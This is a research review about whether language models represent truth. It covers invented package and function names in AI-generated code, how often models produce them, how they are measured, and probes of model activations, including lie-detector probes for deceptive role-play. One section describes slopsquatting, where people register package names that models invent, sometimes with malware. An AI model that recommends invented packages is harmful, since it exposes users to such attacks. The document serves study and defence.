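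To separate plausibility from truth, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of text that states no facts, labelled by whether the model gives a token high probability. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) used it to train probes on Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes trained on centroids, which are quantities derived from a layer's computation, did better than probes trained on activations. The paper treats this as a sign that centroids capture how a model produces a truthful statement. But if a probe trained only on plausibility does well on true and false statements, plausibility and truth are correlated in those statements, so testing another probe on them can't show which of the two it detects.

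Some evidence from fiction suggests that the signals reflect more than plausibility. The claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific is familiar and plausible to anyone who knows the cartoon, yet Dies, Maynard and colleagues found a gap between the activations for such statements and those for facts. Letter patterns in the names didn't fully explain the gap. If the activations reflected only plausibility, we would expect a smaller gap, but fiction also differs from fact in subject and style, which may explain some of it.

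The signals may also reflect familiar wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper tested probes on corrupted statements and found the probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed. Rewording a true statement shouldn't lower a probe's score if the statement remains true, so a probe whose score drops is at least partly detecting the wording.

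### The expected answer and the model's own view

In most probe studies, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on such cases can't distinguish the two, so if it fails when the model has to deceive, the model may still represent the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares this to the problem with negation, where a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish Bürger's two signals. The paper recommends training probes on both truthful and deceptive situations where possible.

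*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sets up a similar conflict through role-play. The researchers asked a model each question five times as a helpful assistant and kept only the questions it answered consistently and correctly. They then had it play a character who denies the facts, and tested whether probes could still recover the assistant's answer. This separates the model's usual answer from the one it gives in a role, but not from the true answer, because the usual answer was true for every question they kept.

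*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes may capture a model's own judgement, which can be wrong, rather than truth itself. This is compatible with the view that models represent truth, since a genuine representation must be capable of error. But if a model wrongly judges that a package exists, even a probe that reads this judgement perfectly will classify the package as real.

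Researchers could test whether a probe detects truth or plausibility in code by pairing real packages that have rare and unlikely names with invented ones that the model gives a higher probability. A probe for truth should rank the real packages higher if the model has learned that they exist, while a probe for plausibility would rank the invented ones higher.

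## What invented packages and functions show

Anyone can count the invented names in the code a model writes, without the access to its activations that probing requires. Churilov, an independent researcher, reports a careful recent count in a preprint.

### How often recent models invent packages

In April 2026, Churilov put almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, half of them about Python and half about JavaScript. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Churilov took the package names from the import lines and install commands in the 199,840 answers, then looked them up on the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two separate lookups failed, and failed again at least 12 hours later. The fourth version of the preprint, from November 2026, gives these rates:

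| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last on the first measure and first on the second. It gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

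All five models invented the same 104 names. These are 4.6% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 42% of the 6,363 times a model wrote an invented name. Random slips would rarely lead models from four companies to the same wrong name, so the errors must have something in common.

Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials may refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and the companies train on similar texts. Models may also stretch a naming convention too far. Programs built with Ember, a JavaScript framework, use modules with names such as `@ember/service`. Models tell people to install packages with such names, but Ember supplies these modules only inside its main package. (Nobody else can register the name, because the Ember organization owns every npm name that begins with `@ember/`.)

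In both explanations, the model follows how programmers write rather than what the registry contains. A sceptic would expect this, but a person who had read the same tutorials and never tried the commands might make the same mistakes.

### Correct lines scored as inventions

Churilov's earlier versions had mistaken correct import names for invented packages, including 26 on the list of names that all five models shared. Correcting this and several other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

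| Why Churilov removed the mention | Number of mentions |
|---|---|
| It was the correct import name of a real package | 189 |
| The package already existed when the model wrote the name | 51 |
| No registry would accept the name | 44 |
| The lookups did not settle the matter | 11 |
| It was another spelling of an existing package's name | 1 |

The scoring wrongly marked the model's correct references in the first two rows as false. These made up about one in six of the supposed falsehoods. A probe that detected truth perfectly would appear to make mistakes if researchers tested it against labels like these.

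Other scoring methods have similar weaknesses. Some modules come with the programming language, so no registry lists them, and *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how much the rate of invention changes when a scorer overlooks this. Documentation can also be incomplete. The machine-learning library PyTorch has had a public feature named `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) found that the official documentation didn't list it until July 2024.

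A scorer that checks names against a single version of a library can't distinguish an outdated name from an invented one. The Python library Matplotlib's function for drawing stem plots accepted a parameter called `use_line_collection` for several releases before the developers removed it, but Miranda-Pena and colleagues give this parameter as an example of an imaginary feature.

Checking names against a registry can also miss errors, because a name passes if any package has it, even one that does something else. In July 2026, PyPI listed about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million. Of the 104 shared inventions, 54 were one character away from a registered name. With so many names taken, a model that guesses a short, plausible name may match an existing package by chance. Counts of invented packages therefore leave out some wrong recommendations.

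### The baseline from older models

Churilov reused the questions from *We Have a Package for You!*, an earlier study in which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models, mostly from 2023, and generated 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% were not on the registries. The average was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, about the same as the best of Churilov's models two years later. The gap between commercial and open models has closed among the best models, since the rate for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, is within the range of the other four that Churilov tested.

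The two studies collected package names differently. Install commands appeared in only 7% of the older models' output, so Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model directly which packages were needed. They asked once with the code it had written and once with the original question, and the second prompt required the response to begin with a package name. If a model had no suitable package to suggest, it had to name one anyway or fail to follow the instructions. Churilov counted only names that appeared in the answers themselves, so removing this pressure to answer may explain some of the fall in the rate for open models.

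A low rate of invented packages also doesn't require much knowledge, because a model can lower its rate by recommending only famous packages. Spracklen and colleagues found that models which recommended fewer different packages invented a smaller share of what they recommended.

### What happens when the same question is asked again

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether inventions are accidents by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and running each one ten more times. The same invented name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. It came back more than once in 58% of cases, so in only about 15% did it come back between two and nine times.

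A short calculation shows what this pattern means. If a name has the same chance p of appearing on each attempt, it appears on all ten with probability p¹⁰ and on none with probability (1 − p)¹⁰:

| Chance p on each attempt | Appears all ten times | Never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 35% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 35% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | 90% |

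Names that the models had a moderate chance of writing would hardly ever end up at either extreme, so the models must have written some invented names nearly every time and others only rarely, with few in between.

But a name can recur every time even if it is only slightly more probable than another. Developers control the randomness of a model's output with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the model picks each option with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the option's probability at T = 1, so a low temperature exaggerates small differences. Suppose that at T = 1 a model writes one name 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. At T = 0.01, the odds in favour of the first name are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million to one.

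In their main experiments, Spracklen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for code and 0.01 for lists of packages. They don't give the temperature for the repeats. If they used the same settings, some of the 43% may have been near-ties.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado reports less repetition. He asked each of four models 20 questions, 100 times each, and told them to say so if they didn't know the answer. His repetition figures range from 13.6% for GPT-3.5 to 24.2% for a model from Cohere. He doesn't define the measure precisely, so these figures are hard to compare with the 43%.

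In a separate test, Spracklen and colleagues prevented four models from choosing unlikely tokens. This should have removed inventions caused by chance selection of those tokens, but the rate of invention rose slightly. Many invented names are therefore the model's most probable continuation. Chance also produces inventions at high temperatures. At the highest setting, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its packages and GPT-4 8.9%.

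### Where the invented names come from

Few of the invented names seem to have been remembered from packages that once existed. Spracklen and colleagues compiled a list of 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI and compared it with the 76,489 different names the models had invented for Python. Only 133 of those names, or 0.17%, were on the list.

Confusion between programming languages accounts for more. Of the same invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages, much as Tom's `contains` belongs to Java. Eight other languages together accounted for less than 1%. The 8.7% is probably too high, because npm was then about nine times the size of PyPI, and a name made up from common words would sometimes match a JavaScript package by chance.

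Few of the invented names were spelling mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues counted the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each one into the nearest real name. One or two changes were enough for 13.4% of the names, but 48.6% needed six or more.

Models invented packages more often on topics they had probably read less about. All 16 models invented more Python packages for questions about topics that became popular in 2023 than for questions about older topics. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this partly to when the training data ended. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models Churilov tested appeared at least two years later and still did worse on the same recent questions. On the Stack Overflow questions, they invented 3.10% of packages for the 2023 topics and 2.28% for the older ones. There may still be fewer documents about the newer topics.

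Larger models, which can memorize more, usually invent less. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, moving from a smaller to a larger version lowered the rate from 39.2% to 20.9% for DeepSeek models, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Google's Gemma, and from 47.9% to 27.6% for Qwen. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented less than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov has no explanation for this.

These findings fit the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which models make errors about arbitrary facts that their training text rarely or never mentions. They fit less well with the idea that a model has no information about which packages exist, because such a model should do equally badly on old and new topics. A sceptic can reply that familiar names are also more probable, which is enough to explain the difference.

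### Invented functions and parameters

Models also invent functions and parameters for packages that do exist. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, counted them together with invented packages, and illustrate what they counted with examples such as these:

| Line of code | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| `from numpy import dataframe` | NumPy has nothing of that name to import |
| `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | The library pandas has no such function |
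| `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | The function exists but has no such parameter |

The function in the second example, `read_jsonl`, does not exist, but its name fits the pattern of real ones. The pandas library has functions named `read_csv`, `read_json` and `read_excel`, so `read_jsonl` is a natural guess for reading a JSONL file. The correct way is to use `read_json` with an extra setting.

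Fan and colleagues started conversations with 200 questions about Python, Scala, R and Elixir, and had another model ask follow-up questions. Without web search, 25.7% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.5 contained something invented, compared with 32.2% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and 50.3% for GPT-5.

These rates are much higher than Churilov's, but they count responses with at least one invented name, and a response can contain many names. If each name had a 1.5% chance of being invented, a response with 20 names would contain at least one invention 26% of the time. Some questions also pushed the models to guess. One asked for five Scala libraries for a specialized job, even though the model might not know of five.

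Cipollone and colleagues looked more closely at what models write in place of the right function. They recorded which functions existed in 29 versions of three popular Python libraries: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They then gave models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, tasks such as naming a function from its description. Their records allowed them to sort each wrong answer into one of three groups:

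- *Wrong choice*: the function exists in that version but does something else.
- *Wrong version*: the function exists, but only in an earlier or later version.
- *Never existed*: the function appears in none of the versions.

When the models got a function wrong, they most often chose another real function and less often invented one. A persistent share of parameter errors involved parameters from another version.

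The three libraries are among the best documented in Python, so a model's training data contains many of their function names to reproduce or mix up. Invention should be more common for libraries that appear less in the training data. Old names matter much more for functions than for packages because between 33 and 71% of the functions in the three libraries appeared, disappeared or changed during the period covered, whereas packages seldom leave a registry.

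Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested three small open models on three sets of programming problems. Between 5.4% and 22.2% of the answers failed with one of the four types of error that they associate with invention, though unclear tasks caused some of these. They also tried blocking inventions with a grammar, a set of rules that lets a model write only names found in a library's documentation. In one example, a model had to draw a horizontal stem plot. Without the grammar, it used the obsolete parameter `use_line_collection`. With the grammar, it used only real parameters, but none of them made the plot horizontal, so the grammar had blocked the false name without supplying the fact the model was missing.

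Users can also introduce the false name themselves. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models requests that mentioned things that don't exist, and recorded how often the models went along with them:

| What the request mentioned | All 17 models | The five largest |
|---|---|---|
| A nonexistent npm package | 94% | 87% |
| A nonexistent Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| A nonexistent Python package or module | 63% | 50% |
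| A nonexistent Java function or class | 33% | 15% |

The figures rest on few examples, with only 12 requests for npm, but the order makes sense. npm has millions of packages, so not having heard of one is a poor reason to think that it doesn't exist. Java's own library is much smaller and very widely documented, so an unfamiliar name there is more suspicious. A model would produce this order if it treated a name's unfamiliarity as evidence that it doesn't exist and gave that evidence the right weight, but also if it had merely seen fewer odd names in Java code.

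### Testing the argument from invented code

Real and invented names are equally fluent within a single answer, and the simplest argument against a concept of truth starts from that fact. Across many answers, however, the names differ. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the different invented names were each produced by only one of their 16 models, whereas real names were spread much more evenly across the models. Someone who compared enough answers could therefore identify many of the invented names without checking a registry. But real names also appear more often in training text, and that alone could explain the difference.

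A wrong name that a model repeats on every attempt looks like a false belief, while one that changes each time looks like a guess. On this reading, the models made both kinds of error, and neither rules out a concept of truth.

This is an inference from behaviour, since the researchers who ran the repeats didn't examine any internal states. It could be mistaken in at least three ways:

- A guess that follows a fixed rule is as stable as a belief. A programmer who always forms package names by joining two obvious words will produce the same name each time, even if she has no opinion on whether it exists.
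- A model may keep writing a name that it would reject if asked, and three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues questioned could usually tell their own inventions from real packages.
- An unstable name need not indicate ignorance. If several real packages can do a job, a well-informed model will also vary its answer.

Repeating prompts that had produced correct names would easily fix the last problem. If correct names varied as much as invented ones, instability would not be evidence of guessing.

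*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) concludes that a lack of knowledge about packages isn't the only problem, because the model also draws an unreliable boundary between real names and plausible ones. In its example, Llama-3.1-8B had to recommend Python packages for working with weather-forecasting tools and listed real packages alongside invented ones. This doesn't establish the conclusion, since a model that knew some packages existed but simply didn't know whether others did could have produced the same list.

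Experiments that retrain models are more informative. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. The rate at which it invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of problems it solved on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Two years later, *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen and Koushanfar, 2026) reported a method that reduced inventions by 88% without lowering scores on coding benchmarks. The method used only data that the model had generated, and it also worked on prompts not used in training.

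This training probably did not teach the model about every package it might later need. The model may already have had information about which names were real and learned to rely on it, or it may have learned only to keep to familiar packages. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the model tasks that require an obscure package. A model that relies on what it knows would still name the package if it had read about it, while one that keeps to familiar packages would avoid it.

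### Nozick's test applied to package names

A package name meets Nozick's third condition if the model wouldn't have written it had the package not existed. A model's weights don't change after training, so without tools it can't respond to later events. If PyPI removed PyYAML tonight, the model would recommend it tomorrow as confidently as before. If we test the condition by removing packages after training, every correct name fails, however famous the package. Maya would fail the same test if she spent the week offline, and nobody would conclude that she lacks a concept of truth.

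How we judge an error can therefore depend on when the package was removed. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had belonged to malware packages that the registries had taken down. A model could not have learned of a removal that happened after its training text ended. It had some chance of learning if the text continued for years after the removal, though few people write about a package that is gone.

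A fair test uses facts that were settled before the training text ended, and the same model can pass it for one package name and fail it for another. If PyYAML's developers had given it a different name at the start, years of tutorials would have used that name and the model would have learned to write it, so its use of "PyYAML" passes. A little-known package may have a name that just joins two words for what it does. If its developers had chosen a less obvious name, a model that builds names from descriptions would still have written the obvious one. The model's answer is correct but, like Tom's belief in `startswith`, it doesn't track the truth.

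Every invented name is a case where the model names a package that doesn't exist. The correct names may still pass Nozick's test, because the test compares only cases that use the same method, and a model may recall one name and construct another. An invention rate of 4 or 5% therefore doesn't show how many of the other names are correct only by luck.

Changes to libraries provide a test similar to going back and renaming a package, which nobody can do. A function may exist in one version of PyTorch and be missing from another, and a model that tracked such facts would change its answer with the version. Cipollone and colleagues stated the version in their prompts, but this made no measurable difference for any family of models. They also could not explain the weaker results on recent versions by how close those versions were to the end of the models' training data. When they supplied the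 relevant documentation, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, so the models could use the facts once they had them.

By this test, the models largely fail to track which function belongs to which version. They may still track whether a library has ever had a function, since most of their wrong answers were real functions. The models also had to answer immediately, without the written reasoning that might have helped them recall when a function changed.

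A more direct experiment would train two small models on the same documents, except that one set would use a less obvious name for a package. Each model would presumably learn the name in its own documents if it appeared thousands of times. The interesting result would be how many times the less obvious name must appear before a model writes it instead of the obvious one.

### A name that someone made real

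Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool named `huggingface-cli`, which people install with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`, although PyPI had no package of that name. As in the Android case, the models had used a real name in the wrong place.

Lanyado registered the name himself and uploaded an empty package. He also uploaded one with a nonsense name, to estimate how many downloads came from programs that automatically scan new packages. By his own account, the empty package had more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. It adds that the downloads may have come from generated code, bad advice on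 forums or users' own mistakes. The wrong command also appeared in the installation instructions for an Alibaba research project, and Hugging Face itself referred to the package in one of its projects until Lanyado told the company.

An attacker could have done the same with a harmful package, a technique called slopsquatting. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented were registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

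Like Soundslice's new feature, Lanyado's upload changed the facts without making the models better at tracking them. The name now passed a check against the registry, but the advice was still bad because the command installed an empty package instead of the tool users wanted. If a coding assistant had tested its answer by running the command, the installation would have succeeded.

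## Whether a model can tell that it is inventing a name

A programmer who has typed an invented method name may admit, when a colleague points to it, that she has never seen such a method. She already had that information but typed the name anyway. A language model may likewise have information that a name is invented and still write it. Researchers can look for this information by asking the model about names it has written or by examining its activations as it writes.

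### Asking a model about its own names

Spracklen and colleagues collected real and invented package names that four older models had produced. They asked each model whether each name was "a valid Python package", first for names it had written itself and then for names that other models had written. Precision is the share of a model's verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of names of a given kind that it identifies:

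| Model | Own names: precision | Own names: recall | Others' names: precision | Others' names: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

CodeLlama called most names valid. Its scores on names it had generated are consistent with accepting about 90% of the real ones and 70% of the invented ones, assuming that both kinds were equally common and that the scores are averages over the two.

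GPT-4 Turbo rejected most of the invented names in the "own" columns, which it had written itself. This counts against the idea that it falsely believed those packages existed, and suggests that it had information it didn't use while writing. Spracklen and colleagues also suggest that models implicitly understand their own patterns of error, but the comparison with other models' names doesn't support this. GPT-3.5 did better on its own names, GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama did worse, and DeepSeek did about equally well on both. The models seem able to judge package names in general, with no special insight into their own.

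A model can write a name and then reject it without being inconsistent. Suppose it has to name a package, and its best candidate has a 30% chance of existing. If a blank answer counts as a failure, as it does under the usual grading, the model should write that name. If someone then asks whether the package exists, the better answer is "no", because there is a 70% chance that it doesn't. Both answers follow from the same estimate, and the model's only failure was to give the name without mentioning how doubtful it was.

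Asking the model for the probability that a package exists would help to separate the two cases, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish. A model that had learned that the package doesn't exist should give a figure close to zero, while one that had made its best guess should give something like 30%.

Judging a name is also easier than producing one. Hart's students could often recognize an answer that they had failed to recall, and Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging. Asking whether a package is valid may itself hint that something is wrong with the name, because people seldom ask this about packages like NumPy. Researchers could avoid the hint by showing the model a real name and an invented one and asking which it would install.

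Spracklen and colleagues drew the real names from the models' own output, which probably contained many famous packages. A model could therefore score well just by accepting familiar names and rejecting unfamiliar ones.

Even a score of 0.89 would be less useful than it sounds, because most of the names a model writes are real. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of its package names, or about 36 in every 1,000. If it correctly judged 89% of the invented names and 89% of the real ones, it would reject 32 of the 36 invented names but also 106 of the 964 real ones, so about three out of four rejected names would be real.

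Researchers could learn more by combining this test with the one in which Spracklen and colleagues repeated their prompts. Some invented names appeared in all ten attempts, which made them look like false beliefs. If a model rejects those names when asked, the repetition must have another cause, such as a strong habit of writing them. If it accepts them and rejects only the names that appeared in some attempts but not others, the false-belief explanation becomes more convincing.

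### Letting the model correct itself

If a model can recognize the names it invents, it should be able to remove them. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues used a procedure called self-refinement. They had two models, DeepSeek and CodeLlama, list packages, judge whether each one was valid, and write a new list without the names they had rejected. The models could repeat this up to five times. DeepSeek's rate of invention fell from 16.1% to 13.0%, but CodeLlama's fell only from 26.3% to 25.5%. CodeLlama's small gain is unsurprising, since it had judged most invented names valid.

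DeepSeek's gain is surprisingly small. If it had caught three quarters of its inventions and replaced each with a real package, its rate would have fallen to about 4%. But a model that rejects an invented name may replace it with another invented one, and it may also reject a real package and invent a substitute.

Later experiments with small open models gave mixed results. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, self-refinement lowered the average rate across eight models and four programming languages from 29.7% to 25.6%. Always choosing the most probable token, with no self-checking at all, gave the same average. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* tested three models on prompts that had led them to invent packages in more than half of five attempts. The table compares the percentage of Python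 packages that two of the models invented before and after self-refinement:

| Study | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16.1 → 13.0 | Not tested |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | 12.6 → 26.4 | 24.5 → 10.8 |
| *Mitigating Package Hallucinations* | 40.9 → 22.6 | 43.1 → 39.0 |

Self-refinement had different effects in the two later studies. In one, DeepSeek's rate of invented names more than doubled, while Llama's fell greatly. In the other, DeepSeek's rate nearly halved and Llama's fell only slightly. The studies used different prompts and settings, so these results can't measure a fixed ability of either model to recognize its inventions. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a third model in the model-editing study, fell from 49.9% to 26.7%, but the share of its answers with at least one real package also fell, from 76% to 69%.

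The gains did not carry over reliably to complete programs. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, models that refined their own code mentioned more packages, both real and invented. Self-refinement was more useful when the researchers planted invented names in the prompts, where it did better than every method that only changed how the model chose its tokens. One possible reason is that the user had supplied the suspicious name, so the model did not have to find it among its own suggestions.

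All the models in these self-refinement tests are small or old. Churilov's results for newer and more capable models don't show whether those models would reject their own inventions if asked.

### Signals that a name is familiar

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to learn what happened inside it when it wrote a name, because its answer to a question about the name doesn't show this. So far they have mostly done so with people, films and cities rather than packages.

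Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model refuse questions about things it knew. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about things it didn't know, when it would otherwise have refused to answer. The researchers had found these features in the version without post-training. According to Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, post-trained models reuse these existing features to refuse questions about unknown names.

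In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's features for declining to answer are active by default. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a known name suppress them and the model answers "basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognize, it says that it can't answer. When the researchers switched on the features for a known name anyway, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

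The same mechanism can fail without intervention. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model could not recall his papers.

This resembles the invention of `pandas.read_jsonl`. Because pandas is very familiar, a mechanism that reacts only to the library's name would let the model answer whether or not it had learned the right function. An invented package is different. The user supplies the unfamiliar name in the question about Batkin, but a user who asks for a package to read weather data supplies no name, so the model has to start writing one before the features have a name to react to.

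In Churilov's results, the models that declined more often did not invent fewer packages in the answers they did give, as they should have if declining protected against invention. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to give usable code least often, for 1.3% of the questions, and had the lowest rate of invention per package mention. GPT-5.4-mini failed most often and had the highest rate. But the comparison covers only five models, and a model can fail to give usable code for reasons unrelated to unknown packages.

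### Signals that a particular fact is missing

Tamoyan and colleagues looked for a signal about individual facts, because a model may recall a film's director but not its composer. In their data, Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for 1,865 of 3,669 names. They gave the model the beginning of a statement, such as one about a film's director, and trained a probe on the model's activations just before it would write the answer.

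To decide which facts the model knew, the researchers checked where it ranked the correct answer's tokens among all possible next tokens. They labelled a fact "known" if more of those tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30%, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. The probe correctly classified 82% of facts it had not been trained on, compared with 51% for guessing. Its AUROC was 0.90 for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. In Pythia, an older family of models, it was 0.55 for the smallest model and about 0.85 for the two largest.

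These labels limit what the result can show. The model's output probabilities determine whether a fact counts as known, so the probe is predicting the model's output from an internal state that helps produce it. A probe on the last layers would almost certainly find some connection. The clear signal in the middle layers is more interesting because it appeared well before the model had finished computing its answer.

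The labels are also generous, because a correct token counts as known even if it ranks 400th and the model would almost certainly write something else. By this standard, the function name `read_json` would count as known even if the model ranked `read_jsonl` higher. A probe for invented names would need stricter labels, based on whether the name the model writes exists.

### Signals of errors in code

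Anthropic had earlier found a feature that reacts to faulty code. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe it in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active when a program contained a misspelled variable name, and also for other faults such as dividing by zero, but not for spelling mistakes in ordinary English. The researchers changed its strength and observed what the model wrote next:

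| Code in the prompt | Change to the feature | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Amplified | An error message, as if the code had failed |
| Faulty | Suppressed | The result the code would have given without the fault |
| Faulty, followed by a prompt for a new line | Suppressed | A corrected version of the code |

The last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. The other two show that the feature affects what the model predicts a program will do. Amplifying it made the model report an error in code that had none. So the feature influences the output whether or not it represents the code accurately, as one would expect of a state that can be wrong.

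Of these interventions, misspelling a variable is the closest to inventing a function, because both produce a name that refers to nothing. But the misspelling is visible in the program itself, since no earlier line defines a variable with that spelling. To detect that `read_jsonl` doesn't exist, the model would have to use what it had learned about pandas.

Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, tried to predict from a model's activations whether the code it had written was correct. In a preliminary experiment, three models wrote ten solutions to each of several hundred tasks. The researchers trained probes on one set of tasks and tested them on another. The probes worked best on activations from the end of the whole answer for DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, and from the end of the code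 for Code Llama.

Such a probe may only be detecting that a task is hard. A stricter test would use the ten solutions per task to check whether the probe can distinguish a model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones for the same task. Even passing that test would not show that the probe detects invented names, because it judges whole programs, which can fail for many reasons even when every name in them is real.

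A method called CoHalLo locates the faulty lines, but it examines a different model from the one that wrote the code. Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *CoHalLo*, proceeded as follows:

1. They trained small code-reading models, such as CodeBERT, to tell code with hallucinations from code without them, using examples that people had labelled.
2. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grammatical structure of the code from the detector's internal activations.
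3. They compared this reconstruction with the code's real structure, to find the parts on which the detector relied.
4. They ranked the lines of code by how strongly those parts pointed to them.

The top-ranked line contained a hallucination in 43% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 83%. Generated code therefore contains clues to its faults that a trained reader can pick up, but the model that wrote the code may not have registered those faults. A teacher can likewise spot a student's invented reference from its odd form, whether or not the student knew it was false. Jia and colleagues also count code that runs but does the wrong thing as a hallucination, so their figures aren't specific to invented names.

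### What activations add to the output

Some researchers think models contain more information about whether an answer is right than their outputs reveal. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of about fifty questions, they recorded a model's activations for the correct answer and for several wrong ones, then averaged the differences to get a direction from wrong towards correct. They then scored new answers by how far their activations lay along this direction.

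On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-2B chose the right answer 66.5% of the time by this method, compared with 44.4% when the researchers took the answer it gave the highest probability. The direction was also better than probability at detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.693 compared with 0.578. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models have a routing problem, in which information about correctness exists inside the model but doesn't reach the output.

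The comparison favours their method because the direction was based on fifty questions with known answers, while the probability method had no examples to learn from. The probability of an answer also depends on its wording, so a model may give a correct but awkward sentence a low probability. In two of the models, the directions for science questions and for questions about popular misconceptions were almost at right angles, so a direction found with one kind of question may be of little use for another. Armstrong and colleagues did not derive a direction for package names.

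Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made a more demanding comparison. They trained a detector on everything they could obtain without looking inside the model: the question, the answer's text and token probabilities, the agreement among repeated answers and, for one of the tasks, the model's stated confidence. Then they measured how much adding activations improved the detector.

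One of their tasks is close to inventing packages. Security specialists keep public catalogues of software weaknesses and methods of attack, in which each entry has its own identifier. The model read the name and description of an entry and had to write the identifier. A response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that was not in the catalogue. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions about security. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and obtained these AUROC scores:

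| Model and task | Output information only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |

Probes detected invented identifiers very well from activations alone, but adding activations to the other information barely improved detection. A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model contains hidden knowledge, because the same information may already be available in its output. The result also weakens the case for using probes to detect invented names in practice, since they require access to a model's internals.

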